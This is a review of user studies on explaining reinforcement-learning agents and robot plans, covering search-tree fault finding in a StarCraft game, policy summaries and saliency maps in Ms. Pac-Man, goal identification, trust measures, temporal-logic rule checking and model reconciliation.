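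Reward bars did help people predict a strategy that most found strange. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. None of its six reward types was for damaging tanks, but many participants expected it to rescue the city. Those who saw the bars predicted these decisions better, though they were still often wrong. At two other decisions, every group did no better than guessing among the four quarters.

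### Looking for errors in a search tree

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe the Oregon State team's next step. The team speculated that people had trouble forming a coherent mental model of the agent because it had no model of the game. It had learned values for its actions without learning to predict their consequences. The team therefore built an agent that predicts future situations and chooses its actions by comparing them.

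The new agent played Tug-of-War, a game the team made with StarCraft II. Two agents fight along two separate lanes, and each has a base at its end of each lane. At up to 40 decision points, 30 seconds apart, they buy buildings that produce soldiers. The soldiers march and fight automatically. An agent wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive to the end, the owner of the most damaged one loses.

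The agent decides what to buy in four steps:

1. One learned function ranks the available actions. The agent keeps its own 20 best and the opponent's 10 best.
2. Another predicts the situation 30 seconds later for every pair of actions, which gives 200 situations.
3. For each of these, the agent repeats the process with five actions of its own and three of the opponent's.
4. A third function estimates the chance of winning from each resulting situation. The agent picks the action that gives it the best chance if the opponent replies as well as possible.

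Even after this pruning, looking just two rounds ahead produces a search tree with 3,000 predicted futures. But the tree consists of small claims, such as "this base will have half its health left", and a person can check many of them separately. A viewer who doesn't know which purchase is best may still know that a damaged base cannot recover.

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* with five of the people who had designed or programmed the system. The five worked together for about four hours, examining games the agent had lost. They focused on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, and on decisions where the estimates varied a lot between actions.

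They found several kinds of error. The agent predicted that a nearly destroyed base would regain health, which the rules forbid. It expected the opponent to have two soldiers of a type that the opponent had no building to produce. Its forecast for one lane changed between two plans that differed only in the other lane. It also estimated that it still had a chance of winning after predicting the loss of its own base, because it kept calculating past the end of the game.

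The group then wrote a script to search six lost games for bases that regained health. It found the error in four of them, at the decision just before the loss. The group did not correct the error and replay the games, so this does not prove that the error caused the defeats. The study had no comparison group. It also had no complete list of errors, so it cannot show what share the experts found. The experts had built the agent, which made them unusually well prepared.

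The search tree was also of some use to ordinary players. In a comparison that Dodge and colleagues summarise, 11 students saw the full tree and another 11 saw only its first level. Those with the full tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the others made 20. However, a full tree gives people more to comment on, and only nine of the 48 comments reported a flaw or something confusing.

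### A procedure for reviewing decisions

The team noticed that participants had to work out how to use the explanations as well as what they meant. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, offer a procedure for this. They adapted it from a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s to discuss training exercises. The army method is for teams, whereas theirs guides one person through an assessment of an agent. It has seven steps, and the assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision or short run of decisions:

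1. **Define the rules.** A facilitator explains the game and how the assessment will work.
2. **Explain the agent's objectives.** The facilitator says what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. **Review what was supposed to happen.** The assessor says what should happen in the next round or rounds.
4. **Identify what happened.** The assessor watches and describes the result.
5. **Examine why it happened.** The assessor suggests reasons, then sees the agent's own explanation.
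6. **Draw lessons from the decision.** The assessor says what the agent should change and, in the original version, whether to let it make such decisions.
7. **Draw lessons overall.** The assessor considers what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

In step 3, assessors commit to a view before they see what the agent does. They can then compare its choice with theirs, and are less likely to accept whatever it did.

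### Finding the fault behind a failure

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure in a controlled experiment on Tug-of-War. They borrow from software engineering the distinction between a failure, which is a visible decision that falls short of the user's standards, and a fault, which is the erroneous reasoning behind it. If the agent neglects a lane because it expects its damaged base there to recover, the neglect is the failure and the expectation is the fault. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a decision that happens to turn out well.

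The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. A coin toss put 33 in the review group and 32 in the comparison group. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, they all watched a replay of the same game, knowing the agent would lose, and examined its explanations for two decisions. The explanations contained ten faults that Khanna and colleagues had selected in advance.

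Both groups saw the same search trees, predicted the agent's action and described what it did. Only the review group also had to explain why the agent did so and say what it should change. They answered similar questions about each problem they reported, and could label the problem. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the comparison group could move freely.

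The researchers scored participants on recall, the share of the ten faults they found, and precision, the share of their reports that identified one of those faults. Someone who files eight reports and identifies two different faults has a recall of 20% and a precision of 25%. Marking the right place in the tree earned half the credit, and describing the fault earned the other half.

| | With the review | Without |
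|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the review group did better on all ten faults. Khanna and colleagues also report that its members were "almost six times as likely" to find any given fault. That figure is an average of odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault, the odds are 40 to 60 and 10 to 90, so the odds ratio is 6 even though the first percentage is only four times the second. The review group's recall was about three times as high as the other group's.

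Since both groups had the same explanations, the gain came from the procedure, but it is unclear which part mattered. Some of the gain reflects the number of reports. If the comparison group had filed 13.2 reports each with its success rate unchanged, its recall would have been about 17%. The review group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, and the study had no group that had to spend the extra time without answering the extra questions. The labels may have helped, because people whose labels referred to the game, to counting or to the agent's predictions tended to find more faults, but better assessors may also write better labels.

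Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of their reports matched none of the ten. The faults were also easier to find than they would normally be. All ten had arisen naturally during the agent's training, but the researchers exaggerated nine because people in pilot tests had rarely found the subtler ones. In one case, they edited the explanation to show 21 soldiers when the agent's buildings could have produced at most four.

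The experiment also does not show how people would judge a sound agent. The participants were all looking for problems, and both explanations contained some. A procedure that makes people report twice as many problems might also make them reject good decisions. To find out, researchers would have to include some decisions without faults and ask participants which decisions they would leave to the agent.

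### Would the review help people who don't know the game?

Nobody in the controlled test was new to strategy games, so it offers no direct evidence about newcomers. But the list of faults gives some reason to think newcomers could find them too, because none requires an opinion about good strategy. Eight of the ten break a rule of the game, for instance when a destroyed base goes on to win or soldiers appear without a building to produce them. The other two are forecasts that clash with those for similar actions. One participant found a problem just by counting nine soldiers where the picture showed six. Tug-of-War was also a custom game, so even experienced players had to learn its rules in the tutorial, and a newcomer could do the same.

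Experience may still have helped in ways the study did not measure. A regular player takes in a crowded screen quickly and has more attention left for the explanation. In the Melbourne experiment, StarCraft experience had no detectable relation to how well people predicted the agent. But most participants rated their experience as low, the game was simplified, and nobody had to look for faults.

It may not matter much whether newcomers can find faults that break a rule. Once somebody has stated the rule, a script can check every tree for violations, as Lam and colleagues did with the bases that regained health. No such script exists for predictions that are possible but unrealistic, such as a small group of soldiers holding off a much larger one. To recognise that fault, an assessor needs a good sense of how such battles usually end, which a half-hour tutorial is unlikely to provide.

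## Ms. Pac-Man: judging an agent from selected moments

A trained agent can play thousands of games, more than anyone has time to watch. A person deciding whether to let it play for them will see a few minutes at most, and their judgment may depend on which minutes they see. In the StarCraft experiments, researchers chose which of the agent's decisions participants saw. Researchers working with the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man have studied how to choose the moments people see, and whether people can judge an agent's skill and goals from them.

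In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for a large bonus. The rules are quick to explain, and agents can play in recognisably different styles, such as hunting blue ghosts or avoiding ghosts altogether.

### Choosing the clips

A policy summary is a set of short clips that show how an agent acts in selected situations. It is a global explanation made of examples rather than rules. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a program that compiles such a summary automatically, much as a scouting agency edits a footballer's matches into a highlights video. The program looks for situations where the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state, s, as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

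I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in a quiet part of the maze, and the agent's three possible moves have Q-values of 8, 7.5 and 7. The importance is 8 − 7 = 1, because even the worst move is only slightly worse than the best. At another junction, with a ghost close behind, the values are 8, 2 and −5. The importance is 8 − (−5) = 13, and a clip of this moment gives viewers a better idea of how well the agent plays when it is in danger.

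In the original study, the program monitored the agent over 50 games and kept the five most important moments. A new state replaced the least important one in the collection if it was more important. Each clip lasted 40 steps: 29 before the important state, the state itself, and 10 after it. The program then waited 50 steps before evaluating another state, so that clips did not overlap.

The five most important moments may all be narrow escapes from the same corner. To avoid repetition, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the collection. Suppose the collection contains states with importance 13, 12, 11, 10 and 9, and the agent reaches a new state with importance 12.5. The basic program would replace the state rated 9 with the new one. If the new state closely resembles the one rated 13, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects it and keeps the less important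 but different state rated 9.

### Dangers missing from the agent's estimates

The program takes its Q-values from the agent, so it selects the moments that are important according to the agent's own estimates. Suppose the three moves at a junction are really worth 8, 2 and −5, but a badly trained agent estimates them at 7, 7.5 and 8. The agent will choose the worst move, but because its estimates differ by at most 1, the program will treat the junction as unimportant and probably leave it out. Viewers may therefore miss a danger that the agent has not learned about.

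Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to pick out states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. A summary can still include such a state by luck, if it falls within a few steps of one the agent does rate as important. The clips also give little idea of how often anything happens. If one clip in five shows a ghost catching Ms. Pac-Man, viewers cannot conclude that this happens in a fifth of games.

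### Choosing an agent to play for you

To test whether the summaries help, Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent they wanted to play for them. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Each person compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play.

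The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, for example, they would choose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game and viewers expected it to die soon.

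The advantage over random clips was clear only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the best and worst differed so much that random clips were enough. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people even more with the two weakest agents, making the odds of a correct choice 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. Its summary of the weakest agent included a clip in which a ghost caught Ms. Pac-Man, and participants often gave this as the reason for their choice.

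People did not always know when a summary had helped them. In the first experiment, they chose between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir think this is because viewers cannot tell what a short summary has left out.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Clips show what an agent does but not what it bases its actions on. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps could show this. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's calculation. The researchers trained three agents that learned from the screen image. One received the game's normal rewards, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received the normal rewards but lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

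They also had to change the measure of importance. Their version of the game had nine actions, and the agents had hardly tried some of them, so the lowest Q-value could be meaningless. They used the gap between the highest and second-highest values instead, which gives 0.5 and 6 in the two examples above, rather than 1 and 13. But this measure can miss important states. "Left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, so if both lead to safety, their values are nearly equal and the state seems unimportant, even when every other move is fatal.

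Each of the 133 participants saw one of four kinds of summary. They selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which agent of each pair should play for them. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Better agent chosen | Score for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
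| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Guessing would give 50% on the choice between agents, so random clips alone were almost useless for making that choice. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved both results when people saw no saliency maps, but only the object score when they did. Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve either result, whichever clips people saw. There were weak signs that the maps helped people describe the agents' strategies. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also saw the maps wrote somewhat better descriptions, mostly because more of them realised that the agents relied on the area close to Ms. Pac-Man.

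Most participants did not mention the saliency maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good if the highlighting covered many parts of the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information. The wide highlighting actually meant that the agent had not yet learned which parts mattered. Huber and colleagues conclude that raw saliency maps may suit developers better than end users. The result also affects how to interpret other experiments, because any study of local explanations has to choose which decisions to explain, and here that choice made more difference than the explanation.

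### Changing the picture until the agent acts differently

Another way to explain a decision is to show what would have changed it. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man takes a long route to a power pill, and a viewer cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the shortest route. A counterfactual image shows nearly the same screen, changed just enough for the agent to choose a different action. If the ghost is missing from that image and the agent goes straight to the pill, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

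*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates these images with a technique that others had used to turn horses into zebras in photographs. It first sorts recorded game screens by the action that the agent chose. One neural network then learns to alter a screen from one action, such as "left", so that it passes for a screen from another, such as "right". A second network is trained to detect the fakes and classify them by action. The first network must also be able to turn the altered screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

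Only 46% to 59% of the images produced the intended action when the researchers fed them back to the three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The rate was 20% to 28% for the only earlier method that works with agents that learn from images. A viewer who trusts an image that fails this test may learn something false about the agent.

Features that stay the same across the images can also be informative. Huber and colleagues also tested an agent for the game Space Invaders that could not see the player's own laser cannon. In their example images, the cannon changed for a normal agent but not for the faulty one. Someone who noticed this could discover that the agent could not see part of the game, a kind of fault that HIGHLIGHTS may leave out.

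In the user study, every participant saw five states selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents, along with the action the agent took in each state. One group saw only these, a second also saw images from the earlier method, and a third also saw images from the new method. Participants earned a point for each agent if they correctly identified the object that mattered most to its strategy.

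The average scores out of three were 0.8 with no images, 1.18 with the earlier method and 1.65 with the new one. The new method did significantly better than both alternatives, but some of this gain may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people for each group and removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual image. This rule could not remove anyone from the group without images, which kept all 30 members, while the new method's group fell to 23. If the people removed were the least attentive, those who remained would have scored higher anyway.

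Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, once to score as many points as possible and once to survive as long as possible. Counterfactual images did not help them choose. Huber and colleagues point out that understanding an agent's strategy is not enough to pick the right agent for the job, because people also need to know which strategy works. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can score more by eating blue ghosts.

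### Guessing the agent's goal

Several of these studies asked people to identify the objects that matter to an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked a more direct question: what is the agent trying to achieve? They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
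- **Eat power pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each power pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every step alive, so that the agent does best by dying quickly.

Because the researchers set the goals themselves, there is a definite right answer. They also included a goal that no sensible player would have. This matters for debugging because a badly specified reward can lead an agent to pursue such a goal.

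The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a game screen with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation, and rated how well each type had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| What people saw | Correct | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
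| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence naming its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers for each type, luck could easily move accuracy two or three percentage points away from 25%, so the last two results are hard to distinguish from guessing. The number of people who did well supports this. If everyone guessed, about five of the 100 would get at least three of their four answers right. Five did so with saliency maps, eight with the next action, nine with expected rewards and 44 with the video.

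### Why seeing the future helped

A single action usually fits several goals. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man turns left at a junction, towards a row of dots and away from a ghost. An agent that collects dots would do this, and so would one that tries to survive. If there is a power pill at the end of the row, an agent that hunts ghosts would do it too. Telling people that the agent will turn left therefore does not help them work out which goal it has. Over the next 40 steps, though, the first agent would probably clear the dots, the second would keep its distance from the ghosts, and the third would eat the pill and turn to chase them.

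The video worked best for the agent that ate power pills and ghosts, at 69.3%, and worst for the one that ate dots, at 40.5%. People often confused the two, which is understandable because an agent heading for a pill also eats the dots along its path.

The reward chart was less successful than it looks. About half the time, people correctly identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but they averaged roughly 30% on the other three goals. The life-losing agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people only had to notice a minus sign. In principle, they could have used the chart to tell all four goals apart: steady half-points mean survival, frequent whole points mean dots, and occasional whole points mean pills and ghosts. Most people did not make these connections. Towers and colleagues note that this was the most technical of the four explanations, since readers had to know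 what a reward is and how the agent uses it.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. For the agent whose goal was to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots". People inferred the goal that would make a human player look at the highlighted objects, but the neural network did not use those objects in the same way.

These results support explanations of the future, but the experiment does not isolate that factor. The most successful explanation was also the only video, and watching an agent play may be easier than interpreting a chart or a still picture for reasons unrelated to the future. Towers had developed both explanations of the future in earlier work, so an independent test would be valuable.

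### Feeling sure and being right

Participants rated their confidence in every answer. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, where people were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% of the time when they felt very confident. When people saw just the next action, for example, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those answers were right. Of the 48 answers they were very confident about, 21% were right.

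Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of how easy the task was or how well they understood the agent's goal. People rated their understanding nearly as high with the sentence naming the next action as with the video, but the video led to almost twice as many correct answers. The reward chart received the lowest ratings but led to the second-highest accuracy, so a developer who relied on the ratings would drop it and keep the less effective sentence.

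One likely reason is that people rate how easy an explanation is to take in. Readers can easily understand "The agent will move left" without noticing that they still do not know the goal, whereas they do notice that the chart is difficult. The survey may also account for some of the participants' poor performance, since several said the task or the explanations confused them, and there were no checks on whether people were still paying attention later on.

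Satisfaction ratings can't replace a test with right and wrong answers, because satisfaction rose with understanding in one study but not in another. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more accurate about the agents' strategies and more satisfied with the videos. In the study of counterfactual images, people who saw the images understood the agents better than people who saw none, but were, if anything, less satisfied. Some of them complained about visual glitches.

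### Why a rise in trust is not necessarily a gain

Researchers often hope that explanations will make people trust an agent more, and this was the aim of Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Amidar, another arcade game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. It looked skilful at hiding from enemies and dodging them, but it played significantly worse when a single enemy was removed. This suggests that it had learned to use the enemies' positions as cues for its moves rather than to avoid them.

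The explanation had three parts. A graph showed how far the agent's reward estimates were from the rewards it actually received, and how much the current situation differed from those in its training. Written commentary explained the graph. "What if" pictures showed whether the agent would still score well after small changes to the board. Eighteen people watched three agents play, some with these explanations and some without, and filled in questionnaires.

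The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that explanations significantly raised trust. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.6 without. If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise about 6% of the time, and the results section calls the difference "not significant". Acceptance of the system was significantly higher with explanations, at 4.02 compared with 2.67. But the acceptance questions asked whether the interface would help someone understand how the agent performs in different conditions. The explanation group's interface had panels designed for that, while the other group's showed only the game, so a large difference was almost inevitable. People with explanations were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform.

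Even a significant rise in average trust would not have shown that people's trust was better calibrated. Suppose that, before any explanation, people give the fragile agent a trust rating of 3 on both familiar and altered boards. A good explanation might change the ratings to 4.5 on familiar boards and 1.5 on altered ones. People would then know when to rely on the agent, but the average would still be 3. A merely persuasive explanation might raise both ratings to 4, which increases the average by a point without helping people tell the two situations apart.

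Gyevnar and Towers call for objective measures and argue that researchers should test an explanation's "actionability", its ability to affect what people do. Such a test also needs a correct answer to compare people's behaviour with, because an explanation can change behaviour for the worse. The saliency maps in the goal experiment, for example, apparently shifted people's answers towards the wrong goals.

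Asking people to choose between agents meets part of this need. Researchers know which agent scores higher, so they can tell whether people's preferences match the agents' abilities. But someone who correctly prefers a 2,732-point agent to a 2,262-point one has not shown that they know how good either is, or when they should take over the controls. Researchers could test that by letting people play in the agent's place and seeing whether they choose to when the agent does badly.

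### Reading the agent's rules

Selected clips can miss a danger, so an alternative is to show people the whole policy in a readable form. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had trained agents play 1,000 games each and recorded each agent's action in every state. They then fitted simpler models to imitate the agents. One was a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. Fifty people looked at Ms. Pac-Man screens and the tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times and, after four trials, asked them to rate their trust in the tree on a five-point scale.

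A neural network first reduces each screen to 16 numbers, called features, and the tree's questions refer only to these, not to ghosts or dots. In one example, the reader checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. It is 6.81, so they go right. Feature 7 is 0, below 1.97, so they go left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so they go left again and reach action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can apply the rules without knowing what the features stand for or why the agent acts as it does. A correct answer in this test therefore doesn't show that a person could recognise a bad rule, only that they can apply the rules they are given. Qian and colleagues list making the features meaningful as future work. The problem hardly arises in Lunar Lander, another game they studied, because its features are physical quantities such as the spacecraft's speed and angle.

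The trees did not always play like the agents they imitated. In Ms. Pac-Man, they scored almost exactly as well as two of the three agents. (The third agent always took the same action, so imitating it was trivial.) In Lunar Lander, one tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the agent's reward. A different kind of model agreed with the agent in only 73% of states but earned 198% of its reward.

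Counting agreements gives every state equal weight, although a few decisions can determine the result of a whole game. Qian and colleagues therefore treat the reward as the main test and agreement as secondary. A further check, based on the importance measure in HIGHLIGHTS, would be to look at where the disagreements occur. By the agent's own estimates, a different move loses at most 1 point in the quiet part of the maze but up to 13 at the junction with the ghost.

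## Robot plans: checking them against written rules and explaining surprises

A robot's behaviour can be written down as formal rules, which a user could read before the robot moves to decide whether everything they permit is acceptable. The numbers in these rules usually stand for something familiar, such as a position, a speed or a time, whereas the decision trees for Ms. Pac-Man referred to numbered features that meant nothing to a reader. In two experiments by researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, people were still much worse at understanding a robot's behaviour from such rules than many researchers claim.

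A group at Arizona State University studied a different problem, in which a robot's plan has already surprised its user and the robot must work out which missing facts would make the plan look sensible.

### What a rule permits

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about how quantities change over time. According to *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), engineers have widely adopted such rules in autonomous driving and robotics. Two of its main operators are G ("globally", or always) and F ("finally", or eventually). The symbol ∧ means "and". A simple rule for a robot on a grid might be:

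F[0,30](x = 5 ∧ y = 1) ∧ G[0,30](y ≤ 2)

In English, the robot must be in column 5 of row 1 at some step from 0 to 30, and it must stay in rows 1 and 2 throughout.

Suppose the robot starts in column 1 of row 1 and wins if it reaches a flag in column 5 of that row within 30 steps. An opponent stands still in column 3 of row 3 and catches the robot if it comes within one square. The robot can win by driving straight along row 1. But the rule's condition y ≤ 2 also lets it drive along row 2, where the opponent would catch it, so the rule is invalid because it does not guarantee a win. Changing the condition to y ≤ 1 makes the rule valid, because every remaining route stays two rows away from the opponent. Also confining the robot to the first four columns would make the rule invalid again, because no route could reach the flag.

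Finding one losing route shows that a rule is invalid, but failing to find one after a few tries does not show that the rule is valid. Likewise, failing to find a better plan after a few tries does not show that a plan is the best.

### Judging rules by reading them

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first checked how much evidence supported the claim that people can interpret formal rules. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social-science research in support, but no paper had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

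Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 people. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods, after the researchers lowered some self-ratings because people's comments showed that they had misunderstood the term.

The study used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue side had to reach a flag, bring it home and avoid any red opponents, who never moved. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 rules, each paired with a starting position. They had to decide whether the rule guarantees a win, no plan can satisfy it, or it permits plans that lose. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

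On average, they judged 13.6 of the 30 rules correctly, or 45%. Guessing randomly among the three answers would average 33%, but half of the rules in the experiment were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average about 50%.

Participants approved rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the grid example, that would mean noticing the route along row 1 and overlooking row 2. Wrongly approving a rule is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the robot can fail while following the approved rule.

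Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, though all the rules were shorter than those most mobile robots would need. The paper gives no separate accuracy score for each format.

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (the correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the people who knew formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues note in the experts' defence that they seldom check rules by hand.

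Judging a single run against a rule seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a trajectory satisfied a rule. These participants were more accurate, perhaps partly because they had training and only two answers to choose from, but they tended to have more trouble with trajectories that broke the rule than with those that satisfied it.

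### Practising with example routes

The follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), tested whether people judge rules better after working through examples. It used a simpler game, in which a robot had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. The rules used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY instead of symbols. Participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%, and the scores are not directly comparable with those of the first experiment.

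One group only read the rules. The other two had to draw routes before they could answer. They could call a rule valid only after drawing three routes that followed it and won, or invalid only after drawing one that followed it and lost. In one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the rule.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
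| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The comparison excluded 12 of the 55 participants: four who did the task while thinking aloud and eight who gave up. That left about 14 people per group, too few to rule out a useful benefit. As a rough estimate, the results are compatible with drawing routes with feedback doing anything from lowering accuracy by 6 percentage points to raising it by 16.

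Many people had trouble following the rules. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. But drawing correct routes did not always lead to a correct answer. When a rule was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that followed the rule. Three winning routes cannot prove that a rule is valid, and Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing them may focus people's attention on too few possibilities.

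One participant used a more promising method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then looked for any way the rule would let that happen. If there was none, they only had to check whether the robot could reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software display routes that only just satisfy the rule.

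In this game, a computer could have searched for a losing route. The researchers needed a goal that a program could check so that every answer would be definitely right or wrong. Real users may want something vaguer, such as a robot that watches out for cyclists. A program cannot check whether a rule captures a goal that nobody has defined, so a person has to judge.

### When a language model writes the rule

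Language models can now translate plain English into STL, but the user still needs to know whether the translation is right. An example in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) shows how easily an error could slip through. The operator's instruction to a robot includes "Do not enter t₁ before you reach g₁", where t₁ and g₁ are places. ChatGPT turned this part into:

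G[0,T](¬t₁ U[0,T] g₁)

Here T is the length of the mission, ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The part in round brackets matches the instruction to stay out of t₁ until reaching g₁. The G in front applies this requirement again at every moment of the mission, including after the robot has visited g₁. By the standard definitions, and assuming the two places don't overlap, a robot that visits g₁ and then enters t₁ breaks the rule, although the instruction allows it.

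The system in that paper checks whether the robot can carry out the mission and reports any infeasible part to the operator. This check might not catch this kind of error, because a robot may be able to satisfy a formula that differs from what the operator asked for.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* describes a way to improve the translation from English into a formula. The program translates its formula back into English, which is far easier, and uses the result to correct the formula. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced this feedback with a simple instruction to try again.

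Other tools let people judge examples instead of formulas. STL Debugger shows example runs for a formula so that its writer can see where the formula differs from what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used it to define dangerous driving situations, and reports that it was useful even to a team with backgrounds in logic. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs and answers questions in plain language, and the program works out the rule. If the experiment with drawn routes generalizes, such tools need to show runs that satisfy the formula but go wrong, because people tend not to think of these themselves.

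### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A user watching a robot may feel that it is doing something odd without having any rule in mind. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) traces such surprises to differences between the robot's model of the task and the user's. A model covers the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The robot's best plan can look foolish to a user whose model differs.

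The robot could choose a plan that the user expects, but that plan may be worse or even impossible. Model reconciliation keeps the plan and corrects the user's model. A complete explanation is a set of corrections after which the plan is optimal for the user too:

cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in that model

Suppose a user expects a robot to reach a storeroom through a corridor in 5 steps, but it takes a 9-step route. The robot's model differs from the user's in four ways:

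- The corridor is blocked.
- The battery is at 60%, not 80%.
- A lift in another wing is out of order.
- The robot can carry two boxes, not one.

In the user's model, the robot's 9-step route is 4 steps longer than the best one. Learning about the battery, the lift or the boxes would not change that. If the user learns that the corridor is blocked, they can rule out the 5-step route, and the robot's route becomes the shortest they know. The smallest complete explanation is therefore "the corridor is blocked".

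This would not be enough if the user also wrongly believed that there was a 7-step route through the kitchen. They would wonder why the robot had not taken it, and the robot would have to correct both beliefs.

To find the smallest explanation, a program starts with the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. Four differences give 16 possible sets of corrections and ten give 1,024, and the program must solve a planning problem to check each set it tries. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests on block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

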